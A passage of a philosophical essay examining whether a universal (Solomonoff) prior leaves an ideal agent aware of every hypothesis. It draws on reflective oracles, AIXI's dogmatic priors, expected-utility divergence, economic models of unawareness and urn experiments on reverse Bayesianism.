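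Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way out in 2015, the reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program can ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed. By the same reasoning, both players in matching pennies choose heads half the time.

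Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used this device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* to prove that if a Bayesian agent's list covers everything a program with the oracle could compute, such a program can also compute a best policy for her. Her list therefore includes worlds containing other agents as powerful as she is. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, because it relied on agents who act on one hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs. They supply a proof for ordinary Bayesian players, who converge to approximate Nash equilibria in known repeated games, and show that the strategies are limit-computable.

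*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to another omission. The usual universal agent treats her own choices as coming from outside her environment, so none of her hypotheses describes a world that contains her. The paper's agents instead have a Solomonoff-style prior over whole universes and predict their own actions along with everything else. Reflective oracles again ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, such an agent can treat her own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, while the standard agent takes the copy's choice as given and defects.

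These results fill a gap, but only for agents who share the same oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, and an opponent who uses a different one may not be on the list. The list also can't include the sequence that always takes the outcome the agent considers less likely and breaks ties by a fixed rule, because the dominance argument would then give a contradiction again.

### What remains of the completeness claim

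Computability theory weakens premise 1 for an ideal agent. She can give positive weight to every computable hypothesis and still come to conceive of a halting oracle, or of an opponent who reasons exactly as she does. A defender of the completeness claim can restrict it to computable hypotheses. The restriction matters little when the agent only has to forecast, because the mixture predicts well even in uncomputable worlds. It matters more when she plays against agents who reason as she does. The theorem that her predictions converge to the truth assumes that the true source is among her hypotheses, and the bound that holds without that assumption compares only predictions, not the results of different strategies. Reflective oracles restore convergence for one class of opponents by adding the missing hypotheses.

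Even the restricted claim fails for a computable agent, because premise 2 is false of her. Her prior gives some computable hypotheses a weight of exactly zero, and one of them can be written as a program only a few lines longer than her own predictor. An opponent with a copy of her program and slightly more computing time than she has can use that hypothesis against her at every step.

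## Hypotheses with long descriptions and very small prior weight

Even an ideal agent, who can evaluate the whole universal mixture, may be effectively unaware of a hypothesis because it has so little weight. How much this differs in practice from real unawareness depends partly on how much evidence she will see before she has to act.

### Starting 280 bits behind

Suppose the true hypothesis takes 300 bits to describe and a false rival takes 20. The true hypothesis then starts with 2⁻²⁸⁰ times the rival's weight, or about 1 part in 2 × 10⁸⁴. Each observation multiplies this ratio by the observation's probability under the true hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

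If the rival gives each observation a probability of 1/2 and the truth gives it a probability of 1, the ratio of the truth's probability to the rival's doubles with each observation and reaches 1 after 280. After 270 observations, the truth still has less than a thousandth of the combined probability, and the agent's forecasts are almost the same as those of someone who has never conceived of it. After 290, the truth has more than 99.9 percent.

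Now suppose the truth only gives a probability of 0.6 to one of the two outcomes, while the rival still says 0.5. (The favored outcome has to vary in a way that takes most of the 300 bits to describe. Otherwise a short program for a biased coin would predict just as well.) The ratio goes up by a factor of 1.2 when the favored outcome occurs and down by a factor of 0.8 when it doesn't. On average, an observation is worth

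$$0.6 \log_2 1.2 + 0.4 \log_2 0.8 \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

so the truth needs about 9,600 observations to draw level, give or take a thousand. At one observation a day, that is 26 years, compared with nine months for the truth that predicts with certainty. The convergence theorems apply to the agent, but they don't tell her whether she has 26 years.

A single observation can provide far more than one bit of evidence. If the true hypothesis starts 280 bits behind a rival in prior weight, one 40-character message can make up the deficit, provided the true hypothesis implies its exact wording and the rival treats it as random 7-bit keystrokes. The handicap is therefore small for an agent who reads a lot when the true hypothesis makes detailed predictions, but severe for one who gets a yes-or-no answer once a year.

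### Deciding once

Improbable hypotheses can still affect what an agent does if she has to act before this evidence arrives. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a patient has a 10 percent probability of cancer after a test. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating a healthy patient. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 and treatment has one of 0.009, so the doctor should treat the patient for cancer even though the patient probably doesn't have it.

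With these costs, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer is above about 1 percent. By the same reasoning, a hypothesis with a probability of 2⁻²⁸⁰ would justify a precaution only if the loss it predicts were at least about 2 × 10⁸⁴ times the cost of the precaution. Even to avert a loss of 100 trillion dollars, the agent should pay less than 10⁻⁷⁰ dollars.

More generally, if all losses lie between 0 and 1, removing a hypothesis with probability w changes the expected loss of any act by at most w. This can change her choice only if the expected losses of her two best acts already differed by no more than about w. In nearly every single decision, then, she does what an unaware agent would do. Hutter's theorem about bounded losses gives her no useful guarantee here, because the loss from one decision is at most 1 and the theorem allows far more than that. If the true hypothesis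 takes 300 bits to describe, she can lose up to 416 in total when an informed agent would lose nothing.

Hypotheses that each have a very small prior weight can still matter together. Suppose that 2²⁸⁰ different hypotheses of 300 bits each, which disagree about the details, all imply that a bridge will collapse tonight. Their combined weight equals that of a 20-bit hypothesis that the bridge will stand, so the agent should stay off it. Someone who had never conceived that a bridge could collapse would have no such hypotheses to combine.

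### What the invariance theorem leaves open

These calculations take the figure of 300 bits for granted, but description lengths depend on the universal machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If a universal machine U needs a translation program of c bits to run the programs of another universal machine V, then the description lengths K of a string x on the two machines satisfy

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

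where c depends on the two machines and not on x. *Law without law* (2017) notes that algorithmic information theorists take this inequality, and a similar one for probabilities, as a reason to choose an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it.

But c can be arbitrarily large. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build another machine V from it. If the first bit of a program is 0, V runs the 20-bit rival. If the first bit is 1, V waits for a million more 1s and then runs the rest of the program on U. V can still run every program that U can, so the prior based on it still gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight. But the rival now has a 1-bit description, and the truth has a description of 1,000,301 bits. The truth now needs about a million correctly predicted coin tosses to catch up, instead of 280. We could just as easily build a machine that gives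 the truth a 1-bit description.

Sterkenburg points out that the theorem's guarantee depends on what we fix first. If we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in description length per symbol shrinks towards zero. But if we fix a string and then choose the machines, the difference can be any size. An agent with limited data and an arbitrary choice of machine is in the second situation.

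The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined an emerald as grue if it is green and has been observed, or blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* writes the two hypotheses as a string of zeros and a string that switches from zeros to ones. The string of zeros is simpler on a "natural" machine, but the switching string is simpler on a "gruesome" machine, and an agent who uses that machine may expect the next emerald to be blue. The predictions of agents using the two machines almost surely converge eventually, but that does not give us a reason to predict green after a finite number of green emeralds.

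Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the dependence on the choice of universal machine by assigning probabilities to the machines. Unnatural machines should be hard to emulate, so he considered a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random and looked for a distribution the process leaves unchanged. He proved that no such distribution exists, and he suggests that every other attempt to remove the additive constants will fail too. He also shows that restricting the process to a subclass of computers can remove part of the dependence, but then someone has to choose the subclass.

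### Concepts that people find easy

People easily grasp some concepts that may need very long descriptions on a machine with no built-in background knowledge. Imagine a fishing village that divides each catch fairly. Everyone gets an equal share, except that a man who has just lost his nets gets more, and someone who stayed ashore gets less unless she was ill or had another good excuse. Any adult in the village can judge a new case in seconds, and they nearly always agree. A program that predicts their verdicts without that background has to specify what counts as illness, work or a good excuse. Nobody knows how long the program would be, but suppose it takes a million bits.

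If the verdicts are yes or no, a program that predicts them perfectly gains one bit per verdict on a shorter program that treats them as coin tosses. At one verdict a day, it needs more than 2,700 years to catch up. A visitor from the next village could learn the rule in an afternoon, because her upbringing works like a machine on which "fair" has a short description.

A defender of universal priors would reply that the agent need not start with the verdicts. Once she has read the village's letters, stories and court records, the rule's description length is only the further bits needed to specify it. "Judge these cases as the people in the records would" might take a few dozen. Similarly, Hutter's million-bit picture becomes easy to predict once the agent has seen it.

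The reply is correct, but it moves the penalty for length to an earlier time. Programs that contain the village's idea of fairness are a million bits longer than similar programs that treat the villagers' judgments as noise, so they have far less weight before she reads the records. They can make up the difference only by predicting the records better. If the idea saves one bit per page, she needs a million pages, or more than 3,000 books of 300 pages each. The village may not have written that much, and it may never have written down the parts of the rule that everyone takes for granted.

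*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the disadvantage of starting without earlier data by comparing AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent with a universal prior, to agents that start with much knowledge about Earth. Those agents do better on Earth, and nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. But Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

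### How the choice of machine can fix what an agent does

AIXI chooses an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It maximizes expected discounted future reward under a universal mixture of environments that react to its actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of universal Turing machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, even though its prior excludes no computable environment.

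The main construction is what they call the dogmatic prior. I will describe it for a choice between two levers.

1. Pick any policy that a program can carry out, such as always pulling the left lever.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like an ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, and gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.
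3. Give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

The result is still a universal mixture, since every environment keeps a positive weight. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, the two parts give its observations the same probability, so those observations never change their shares. With ε = 0.01, the agent's probability that the right lever leads to hell stays at 1/1.01, or about 99 percent. Pulling the right lever therefore has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. The agent keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so, even if the right lever would give a reward of 1 every time.

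The hypothesis that the right lever is safe has positive weight, and one pull with a positive reward would rule out the hypothesis that it leads to hell. But the agent never pulls the right lever, so it behaves like an agent that doesn't know the lever exists. More time doesn't help, because its prior leads it to avoid the only action that would provide the evidence it needs.

The same thing can happen in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. The construction requires AIXI to value rewards beyond the next one. Otherwise, the threat of hell has no effect and AIXI predicts well.

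Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents that care only about the first m steps. Suppose the agent has two possible actions at each step. The machine reads the first m bits of every program as instructions, one per step, to swap or keep the agent's action. Every program has equally long counterparts with every other list of instructions, so the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of its first m observations and rewards, and every policy is optimal.

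In pure prediction, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of errors, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind both priors unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require that it and some reference machine can simulate each other with short translation programs. They object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Judging by their figures, a dogmatic machine also seems able to meet this requirement. With ε = 0.01, it needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the translation program in the other direction is short if the policy is simple.

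One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed, does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever machine defines its prior. The drawback is that it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Another remedy is to restrict the prior to environments in which the agent can recover from any mistake. An agent with such a prior learns to act optimally if it also looks further and further ahead, but the prior is no longer universal.

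### When a low weight is correct

Someone could accept all this and still deny that a low weight amounts to unawareness. Any prior has to give nearly all long hypotheses a tiny weight, and an agent who took each of them seriously before seeing any evidence would be mistaken. On this view, an agent who gives a hypothesis a low weight has an opinion about it, usually the right one, while an unaware agent has none.

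This seems right for a hypothesis that has nothing to distinguish it from a huge number of others. If a stranger predicts the results of the next 300 coin tosses, it is reasonable to ignore him until the tosses begin to match what he said. The village's idea of fairness also has a low weight, but only because it takes so many bits to specify on a bare machine. Anyone who lives in the village would consider it by far the most likely explanation of the verdicts.

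To defend that low weight, we would need a reason to think that hypotheses with short programs on this particular machine are more likely to be true. The theorems about universal priors don't provide one, because they hold for every universal machine. Sterkenburg allows that somebody might find a good independent argument that one machine is the most natural, but he suspects that it would amount to an argument for a particular set of inductive assumptions. So I think de facto unawareness is a fault in the prior only when the low weight is a mistake.

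### Testing with evidence and with stakes

An agent who gives a hypothesis very low weight may behave just like one who is unaware of it, but the two would respond differently to evidence. If the hypothesis has positive weight and no rival predicts the same observations, enough data will lead the agent to favor it. If she has never conceived of it, no amount of data will, and she can adopt it only through awareness growth. The ability to learn from the data doesn't help an agent who never sees them or who has already committed to a policy. An agent who uses a practical approximation that discards long programs is in the same position as an unaware agent with respect to the hypotheses it discards, since no amount of data will lead her to favor them.

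The other test is how she would respond to higher stakes. Suppose one of her options leads to a loss if the hypothesis is true, and that loss grows while everything else stays the same. If she gives the hypothesis a probability of 2⁻²⁸⁰, she will avoid the option once the loss is more than about 2²⁸⁰ times what she gives up by avoiding it. An unaware agent will never avoid it for this reason, however large the loss becomes.

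But this test only works if the loss can grow that large, and if the agent's utilities have no upper limit, a universal prior can let one improbable hypothesis dominate her expected utility. A number like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ has a very short description. Suppose a 100-bit program describes a world in which the agent receives that much utility. The program's weight is about 10⁻³⁰, which removes only about 30 of the number's ten billion digits, so this hypothesis dominates until another has an even larger payoff.

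de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that the sum never settles. He assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what she perceives and that a program can find perceptions worth more than any given amount. The proof takes a list of all programs and lets B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B(n) exceeds any function that a program can calculate for infinitely many n. For each of these numbers, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then gives her at least that much utility. The weights of these environments have a lower limit that a program can calculate, so B(n) outgrows the rate at which they shrink. Infinitely often, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1.

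A sum of infinitely many terms of that size has no finite total. Every policy's expected utility is therefore infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between any two policies. This is the reverse of unawareness, because hypotheses she has almost no reason to believe determine the calculation.

De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid his result. The agent's utility could depend on something other than her perceptions, in which case the result doesn't apply and the answer depends on the utility function. She could also have a utility function that no program can calculate. For example, if the value of a sequence of perceptions is the length of its shortest description, her utilities are unbounded but their expected value is finite. Or she could consider a smaller class of hypotheses, but then she would give some computable ones zero weight.

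De Blanc thinks the simplest approach may be to bound utility. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function only if the function is bounded. But a bound brings back de facto unawareness. If the worst possible loss is 2¹⁰⁰ times the disutility of a precaution, no single hypothesis with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can justify taking the precaution, whatever disaster that hypothesis describes.

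## Formal definitions of unawareness in economics and logic

The evidence and stakes tests distinguish an unaware agent from one who gives a hypothesis a tiny weight, but only by how they behave. Economists and logicians have tried to define unawareness itself, partly because people who overlook a contingency can't write a contract that covers it. Their best-known result is that the usual mathematical model of knowledge does not allow for unawareness. An agent with a universal prior is usually described with a model of that kind, so the result can look like a proof of the completeness claim.

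### Knowledge as a set of states

The model starts with a set Ω of states, each of which completely describes one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. "It will rain tomorrow", for example, is the set of all states in which it does. In each state ω the agent regards some set of states P(ω) as possible, and she knows an event E if all of those states belong to E:

$$K(E) = \{\omega \in \Omega : P(\omega) \subseteq E\}$$

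K(E) is also a set of states, so it is an event, and we can ask whether the agent knows that she knows E or knows that she doesn't know it.

Economists usually assume that P divides the state space Ω into separate cells and that the agent learns which cell contains the true state. She then always knows what she doesn't know. If part of her cell lies outside the event E, she doesn't know E in any state of the cell, so she knows that she doesn't know it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, find this absurd for someone who has overlooked a possibility. They mention the economist Oliver Hart, who planned his house without foreseeing that city regulations would prevent him from putting the driveway where he wanted it. He didn't know about the regulations or realize that he was missing this information.

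Some economists tried to capture such cases by no longer requiring an agent's possibility sets to form a partition. In an example about Sherlock Holmes and Watson, the dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. Watson understands either noise. On a silent night Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson concludes nothing and still thinks a man or a strange dog may have come. If a is the state with a human intruder, b the one with a dog and c the one with neither, and P(x) is the set of states Watson considers possible in state x, then P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. In state c Watson does not know that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he lacks this knowledge, because he hasn't ruled out a, the state in which he would have it. So he seems to be unaware of the event that there is a human intruder.

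### The impossibility theorem

U(E) is the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions.

1. Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
2. KU-introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event E, so K(U(E)) = ∅.
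3. AU-introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

A further assumption, necessitation, is that K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows any event that is true in every state. This holds automatically when a set P(ω) defines her knowledge, because P(ω) always lies inside Ω. Together the four assumptions imply that she is never unaware of anything:

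$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K \neg K(U(E)) = \neg K(\Omega) = \emptyset$$

Suppose the chess player is unaware of the en passant capture. By AU-introspection, she is also unaware of her unawareness, so by plausibility she doesn't know the event "I don't know that I am unaware of the en passant capture". But by KU-introspection that event is true in every state, so by necessitation she does know it.

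Watson violates AU-introspection. He is unaware of the human intruder only in state c, so his being unaware of the intruder is the event {c}. He never knows {c}, and he always knows that he doesn't know it, so he is aware of it. In state c, he would therefore be unaware of the intruder but aware of his own unawareness of the intruder.

Monotonicity means that an agent who knows E also knows everything that E implies. Even if we drop necessitation and assume only monotonicity, an agent who is unaware of one event knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues find a three-state example that violates both assumptions and allows some unawareness, but in it the agent can be aware of a proposition p without knowing that p implies p. If we rule this out, an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of all events and knows nothing.

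### Full awareness as an assumption

To apply the theorem to a universal prior, let the states be all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. An agent who has seen t symbols considers every sequence that begins with them possible. The sets of sequences that share their first t symbols partition the space, so necessitation holds, and by the theorem she is unaware of nothing. The result is the same if knowing an event means giving it probability one, provided we rescale the prior so that the whole space has probability one.

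The same argument applies to the gambler who considered only a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If these two hypotheses are the states, necessitation holds and she is aware of every event in the model, even though she never thought of a coin that alternates. The model has no event for alternation, so it cannot represent her unawareness of it. Full awareness follows from using a single fixed state space, whether or not the prior on that space is universal.

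Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of states both as the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and as the agent's own descriptions. An agent who overlooks something should have less complete descriptions than the analyst. The third premise of the completeness claim, that an agent is aware of every hypothesis to which her prior gives positive weight, assumes that the two sets of descriptions are the same.

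Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, distinguishes two accounts of why Bayesianism has trouble with new ideas. In the first, the agent already has a probability for every proposition, as defenders of the completeness claim hold. In the second, the agent has already assigned all the probability to a limited set of propositions, as the gambler has.

A standard model also has a property that Dekel and colleagues call event sufficiency. If two statements are true in the same states, the agent is aware of one exactly when she is aware of the other. Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If he was right, the statements "every symbol is 0" and "the nth symbol is 1 exactly when 2n is above 2 and is not the sum of two primes" describe the same single sequence. A child who has never heard of primes understands only the first statement, but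 a model whose states are sequences cannot represent this difference.

### Richer and poorer spaces

Models that allow unawareness distinguish the analyst's space of descriptions from the agent's. For each model, we can ask whether a universal prior could supply the analyst's space while a bounded agent uses a smaller one.

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a model that attaches to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state she regards as possible, and explicitly if it is also on her list. The chess player implicitly knows that her opponent either will or won't capture en passant, since this is true in every state, but she doesn't know it explicitly because it isn't on her list. The lists can be arbitrary, so an agent may be aware of one sentence but not of another that is true in exactly the same states.

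A universal prior fits this model easily, since it can supply the implicit probabilities while a finite list contains the hypotheses the agent has written down. In the example with three programs, suppose she has written down only the three-bit and five-bit programs. The full prior gives these two 79.5 and 19.9 percent, and the remaining 0.6 percent to a program she has never thought of. The model leaves open whether her own probabilities should be 79.5 and 19.9 percent, which add up to less than 100 percent, or 80 and 20 percent. It also doesn't explain how a bounded agent could know these figures, since no program calculates them for the full prior.

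In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) replace the single state space with many, ordered by how much each can describe. For example, a poor space with two states might describe only whether a chess opponent will give check on her next move. A richer space with four states also describes whether she will capture en passant. Each state in the richer space corresponds to the poor state with the same answer about check. A player who is unaware of en passant regards only the poor states as possible, and in those states the event "she captures en passant" is neither true nor false.

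This blocks the proof of the impossibility theorem at its third step. K(U(E)) still contains no states, but its negation now contains only the states rich enough to describe E, instead of all states. The player's own states are not among them, so she need not know the negation.

Here too, the richest space could be the set of complete game records, with a universal prior over it. The probability of a state in a poorer space is the sum of the probabilities of the rich states that correspond to it. If the prior assigns 3 percent to a check with an en passant capture and 17 percent to a check without one, a player unaware of en passant assigns 20 percent to a check. The tenant who overlooked that her landlord might sell is harder to model this way. Every state in which he sells would need a counterpart in her poorer space, but that space contains only "the rent rises" and "the rent doesn't rise",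 and neither describes a sale. The model therefore suits an agent whose descriptions lack detail better than one who has left out a possibility.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) uses a single collection of possibilities, some more specific than others. One possibility may settle that Ann plays "up" in a game but leave open what Bob plays, and more specific ones add that he plays "left" or "right". A separate rule determines which possibilities the agent can entertain. The agent is aware of an event if she can distinguish it from its negation starting from any possibility she can entertain.

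We can adapt Holliday's model to sequences by using strings with blanks. The string 1_0 specifies only the first and third symbols. An agent who cannot conceive of the second observation considers only strings with a blank in the second place. She is aware of the event "the third symbol is 0", because she can fill in the third place while leaving the second blank. She is unaware of "the second symbol is 0" and of "the second and third symbols are equal". The universal mixture can supply probabilities for the model, since it gives 1_0 the sum of its probabilities for 100 and 110, but Holliday only sketches how to add probability.

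Holliday avoids the impossibility theorem by weakening plausibility, which Dekel and colleagues consider the most basic of their three conditions. Suppose there is no state in which the chess player knows that en passant will occur. Then "she does not know it" is true in every state, so it is the same event as "it is raining or it is not raining", which she knows. Plausibility would therefore make her aware of en passant because she knows something trivial. A model by Fritz and Lederman (2015), which Holliday compares with his own, also rejects plausibility. It keeps ordinary states and groups together those that the agent cannot distinguish in thought. She is aware of an event only if each group lies entirely inside or entirely outside it.

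Holliday also criticizes a definition that Heifetz and colleagues adopt, on which an agent is unaware of an event if and only if she doesn't know it and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. An investor might believe he knows that a firm is profitable when the firm is committing fraud. He doesn't know that it is profitable, since it isn't, and he doesn't know that he lacks this knowledge. Under the definition, he is unaware of the idea that the firm is profitable, even though he invested because he believed it. He may instead be unaware of the type of fraud.

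The main theorem in Holliday's paper applies to any collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not". It allows any pattern of awareness that meets three conditions: the agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation, she is aware of the event that is always true, and if she is aware of two events, she is aware of their conjunction. The events to which a universal prior gives probabilities form such a collection. A model can therefore consistently combine a universal prior over all computable hypotheses with an agent who is unaware of many of them. The completeness claim needs an argument that this combination never occurs.

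### Keeping the ratios

These models describe an agent's awareness at one time. When it grows, she needs new probabilities, and the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for them in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. If s and s′ are possibilities she was already aware of, and π₀ and π₁ are her probabilities before and after the growth, then

$$\frac{\pi_0(s)}{\pi_0(s')} = \frac{\pi_1(s)}{\pi_1(s')}$$

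Suppose the tenant gives 60 percent to a higher rent and 40 percent to an unchanged one. Then it occurs to her that the landlord might sell, and she gives a sale 10 percent. Reverse Bayesianism requires the other two to keep their ratio of 3 to 2, so they fall to 54 and 36 percent. It doesn't determine how much the new possibility should get. If the landlord later promises not to sell, and his promise has no bearing on the rent, she conditionalizes and returns to 60 and 40. Conditionalization removes possibilities from a fixed space and rescales the rest, and reverse Bayesianism undoes this step.

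The ratio rule holds for a bounded agent whose probabilities are always those of the universal prior, rescaled to the hypotheses she is aware of. In the example with three programs, she starts with 80 and 20 percent. When she thinks of the ten-bit program, she moves to 79.5, 19.9 and 0.6 percent, and the first two keep their ratio of 4 to 1. They would keep it whichever programs she thought of next, because it depends only on their own weights. The rule still holds after she sees evidence, because evidence multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a factor that doesn't depend on which other hypotheses she is aware of. For such an agent, the universal prior also determines the new hypothesis's share, which Karni and Vierø leave open.

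If awareness growth always worked like this, the completeness claim would be nearly right, because growing awareness would only reveal more of a fixed prior. Steele and Stefánsson deny that the ratio rule holds in general. They offer counterexamples and accept that awareness growth can change an agent's beliefs radically and unpredictably. A new possibility can affect the relative probability of the old ones. For instance, the thought that the landlord might sell could lead the tenant to suspect that he needs money. A landlord who needs money and keeps the apartment is more likely to raise the rent, so the tenant might reasonably change her ratio of a higher rent to an unchanged one from 3:2 to 3:1. If she gives a sale 10 percent, she would then give a higher rent 67.5 percent and an unchanged one 22.5 percent.

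A defender of universal priors could reply that an ideal agent would have considered the landlord's finances from the start, so her ratio would never have been 3 to 2. That seems right, but it means the tenant's original probabilities were not a rescaled part of the ideal agent's. The tenant's unawareness left out one possibility and also affected how she judged the others. If a friend had suggested the sale, the defender could also count the suggestion as evidence and explain the new ratio by conditionalization. This is harder when the tenant thinks of the sale herself, unless her own thoughts are part of the data.

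Romanovskiy gives two further counterexamples but keeps the rule. He finds it appealing because it makes the smallest change needed to accommodate a new possibility, just as conditionalization does for new evidence. It can therefore be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs even though it has exceptions.

### Testing the rule with urns

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people follow the ratio rule. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but they were not told these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second, previously hidden urn, showed the participants one ball from it and emptied it into the first. The second urn had held 15 balls, all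 worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. The participants then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

Some groups heard at the start that the urn held exactly two prizes, while others heard that the experimenters might add new balls at any point. Becker and colleagues wanted a surprise that was unannounced and also affected payment. Combining these features might have deceived people, so they split them between the groups. In the group without a warning, the first payment still depended on the original urn.

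An observer who knew the contents would have lowered the probability of the 80-token prize by 8 points, from 40 to 32 percent, and that of the 190-token prize by 12 points, from 60 to 48 percent. Participants' average reductions were between 7.5 and 10.2 points for the 80-token prize and between 10.8 and 13.6 points for the 190-token prize. The table shows whether the ratio between the two probabilities changed. A Bayes factor above 3 counts as strong evidence that it did not change on average.

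| Group | Participants | Kept exactly the same ratio | p-value for a change, corrected | Bayes factor for no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, low new prize | 75 | 23 | 1.000 | 14.8 |
| No warning, high new prize | 75 | 12 | 1.000 | 6.6 |
| Warning, low new prize | 93 | 23 | 1.000 | 9.7 |
| Warning, high new prize | 100 | 10 | 0.043 | 16.4 |

Only 68 of these 343 people kept the ratio exactly. The rest raised or lowered it, mostly by a little, and their changes roughly cancelled out, so the evidence supports the rule as a description of the average participant. In the last group, more people moved the ratio in one direction than the other, but the changes were small.

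In the second experiment, 174 participants each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, each containing two to four colors. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each color seen so far and of colors not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios just before and just after a new color appeared. None of nine comparisons showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests, though two of the Bayes factors were below 3. Many participants left all their estimates unchanged, perhaps because a button filled in their previous answers.

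Both experiments make the ratio rule easy to justify. Nobody removed any of the old balls, so an observer who had expected the second urn all along would have kept the ratio too. People handled this case well on average, but the experiments don't cover a new possibility that changes the significance of the old ones. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a condition in which the whole regime may have changed, and participants in it eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's objection, since the rule seems to describe people only as long as their old model remains part of the new one.

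### Knowing that one is unaware

The conditions in the impossibility theorem allow an agent some knowledge of her own unawareness. KU-introspection implies that Hart cannot know he is unaware of the driveway regulations in particular, but Dekel and colleagues consider it quite plausible that an agent knows there is something she is unaware of, as long as she doesn't know what it is.

In later work Karni and Vierø represent this with an extra outcome x, which stands for anything the agent cannot describe. Becker and colleagues illustrate it with a student choosing between two graduate schools, each of which may lead to a research job or a teaching job. The two schools can turn out in four ways, or nine if either may also lead to x. When she realizes that she could end up in the private sector, that becomes an outcome she can describe, and x covers whatever is left. Her probability for x may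 then fall, if she thinks fewer surprises remain, or rise, if she thinks there are more than she had supposed. Open-minded Bayesianism, a proposal in the philosophy of science, similarly reserves a place for theories that nobody has conceived.

In the first urn experiment, 327 of the 344 participants left no probability for an unseen prize before the surprise. A general warning that new balls might arrive barely affected these probabilities, since 182 of the 193 people who heard it also left none. They did ask for more money to give up a draw from the urn, which Becker and colleagues interpreted as hope about the unknown. In the second experiment, which required an explicit estimate for unseen colors, about a third of participants still expected another color after 30 draws. In the conference slides *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) report that participants' estimates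 for what had been unseen grew significantly once a new color made them split it into parts, a tendency psychologists call unpacking bias.

The probabilities that Solomonoff's prior assigns to the next symbol can add up to less than one. The missing probability belongs to programs on the list that get stuck without producing another symbol. Its size depends on how those programs behave, not on what the agent has failed to think of, so it can't serve as x. Once we rescale the prior to remove the gap, no probability remains for an outcome outside the list.

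Steele and Stefánsson argue that anticipating one's own awareness growth requires only a modest departure from Bayesianism. They describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that it may eat native plants instead. She can't predict that she will come to think of native plants, but she could learn from other imported species that such releases tend to have unforeseen effects. Their main example is the proposal to cool the planet through solar radiation management, whose consequences even its supporters admit they cannot fully predict.

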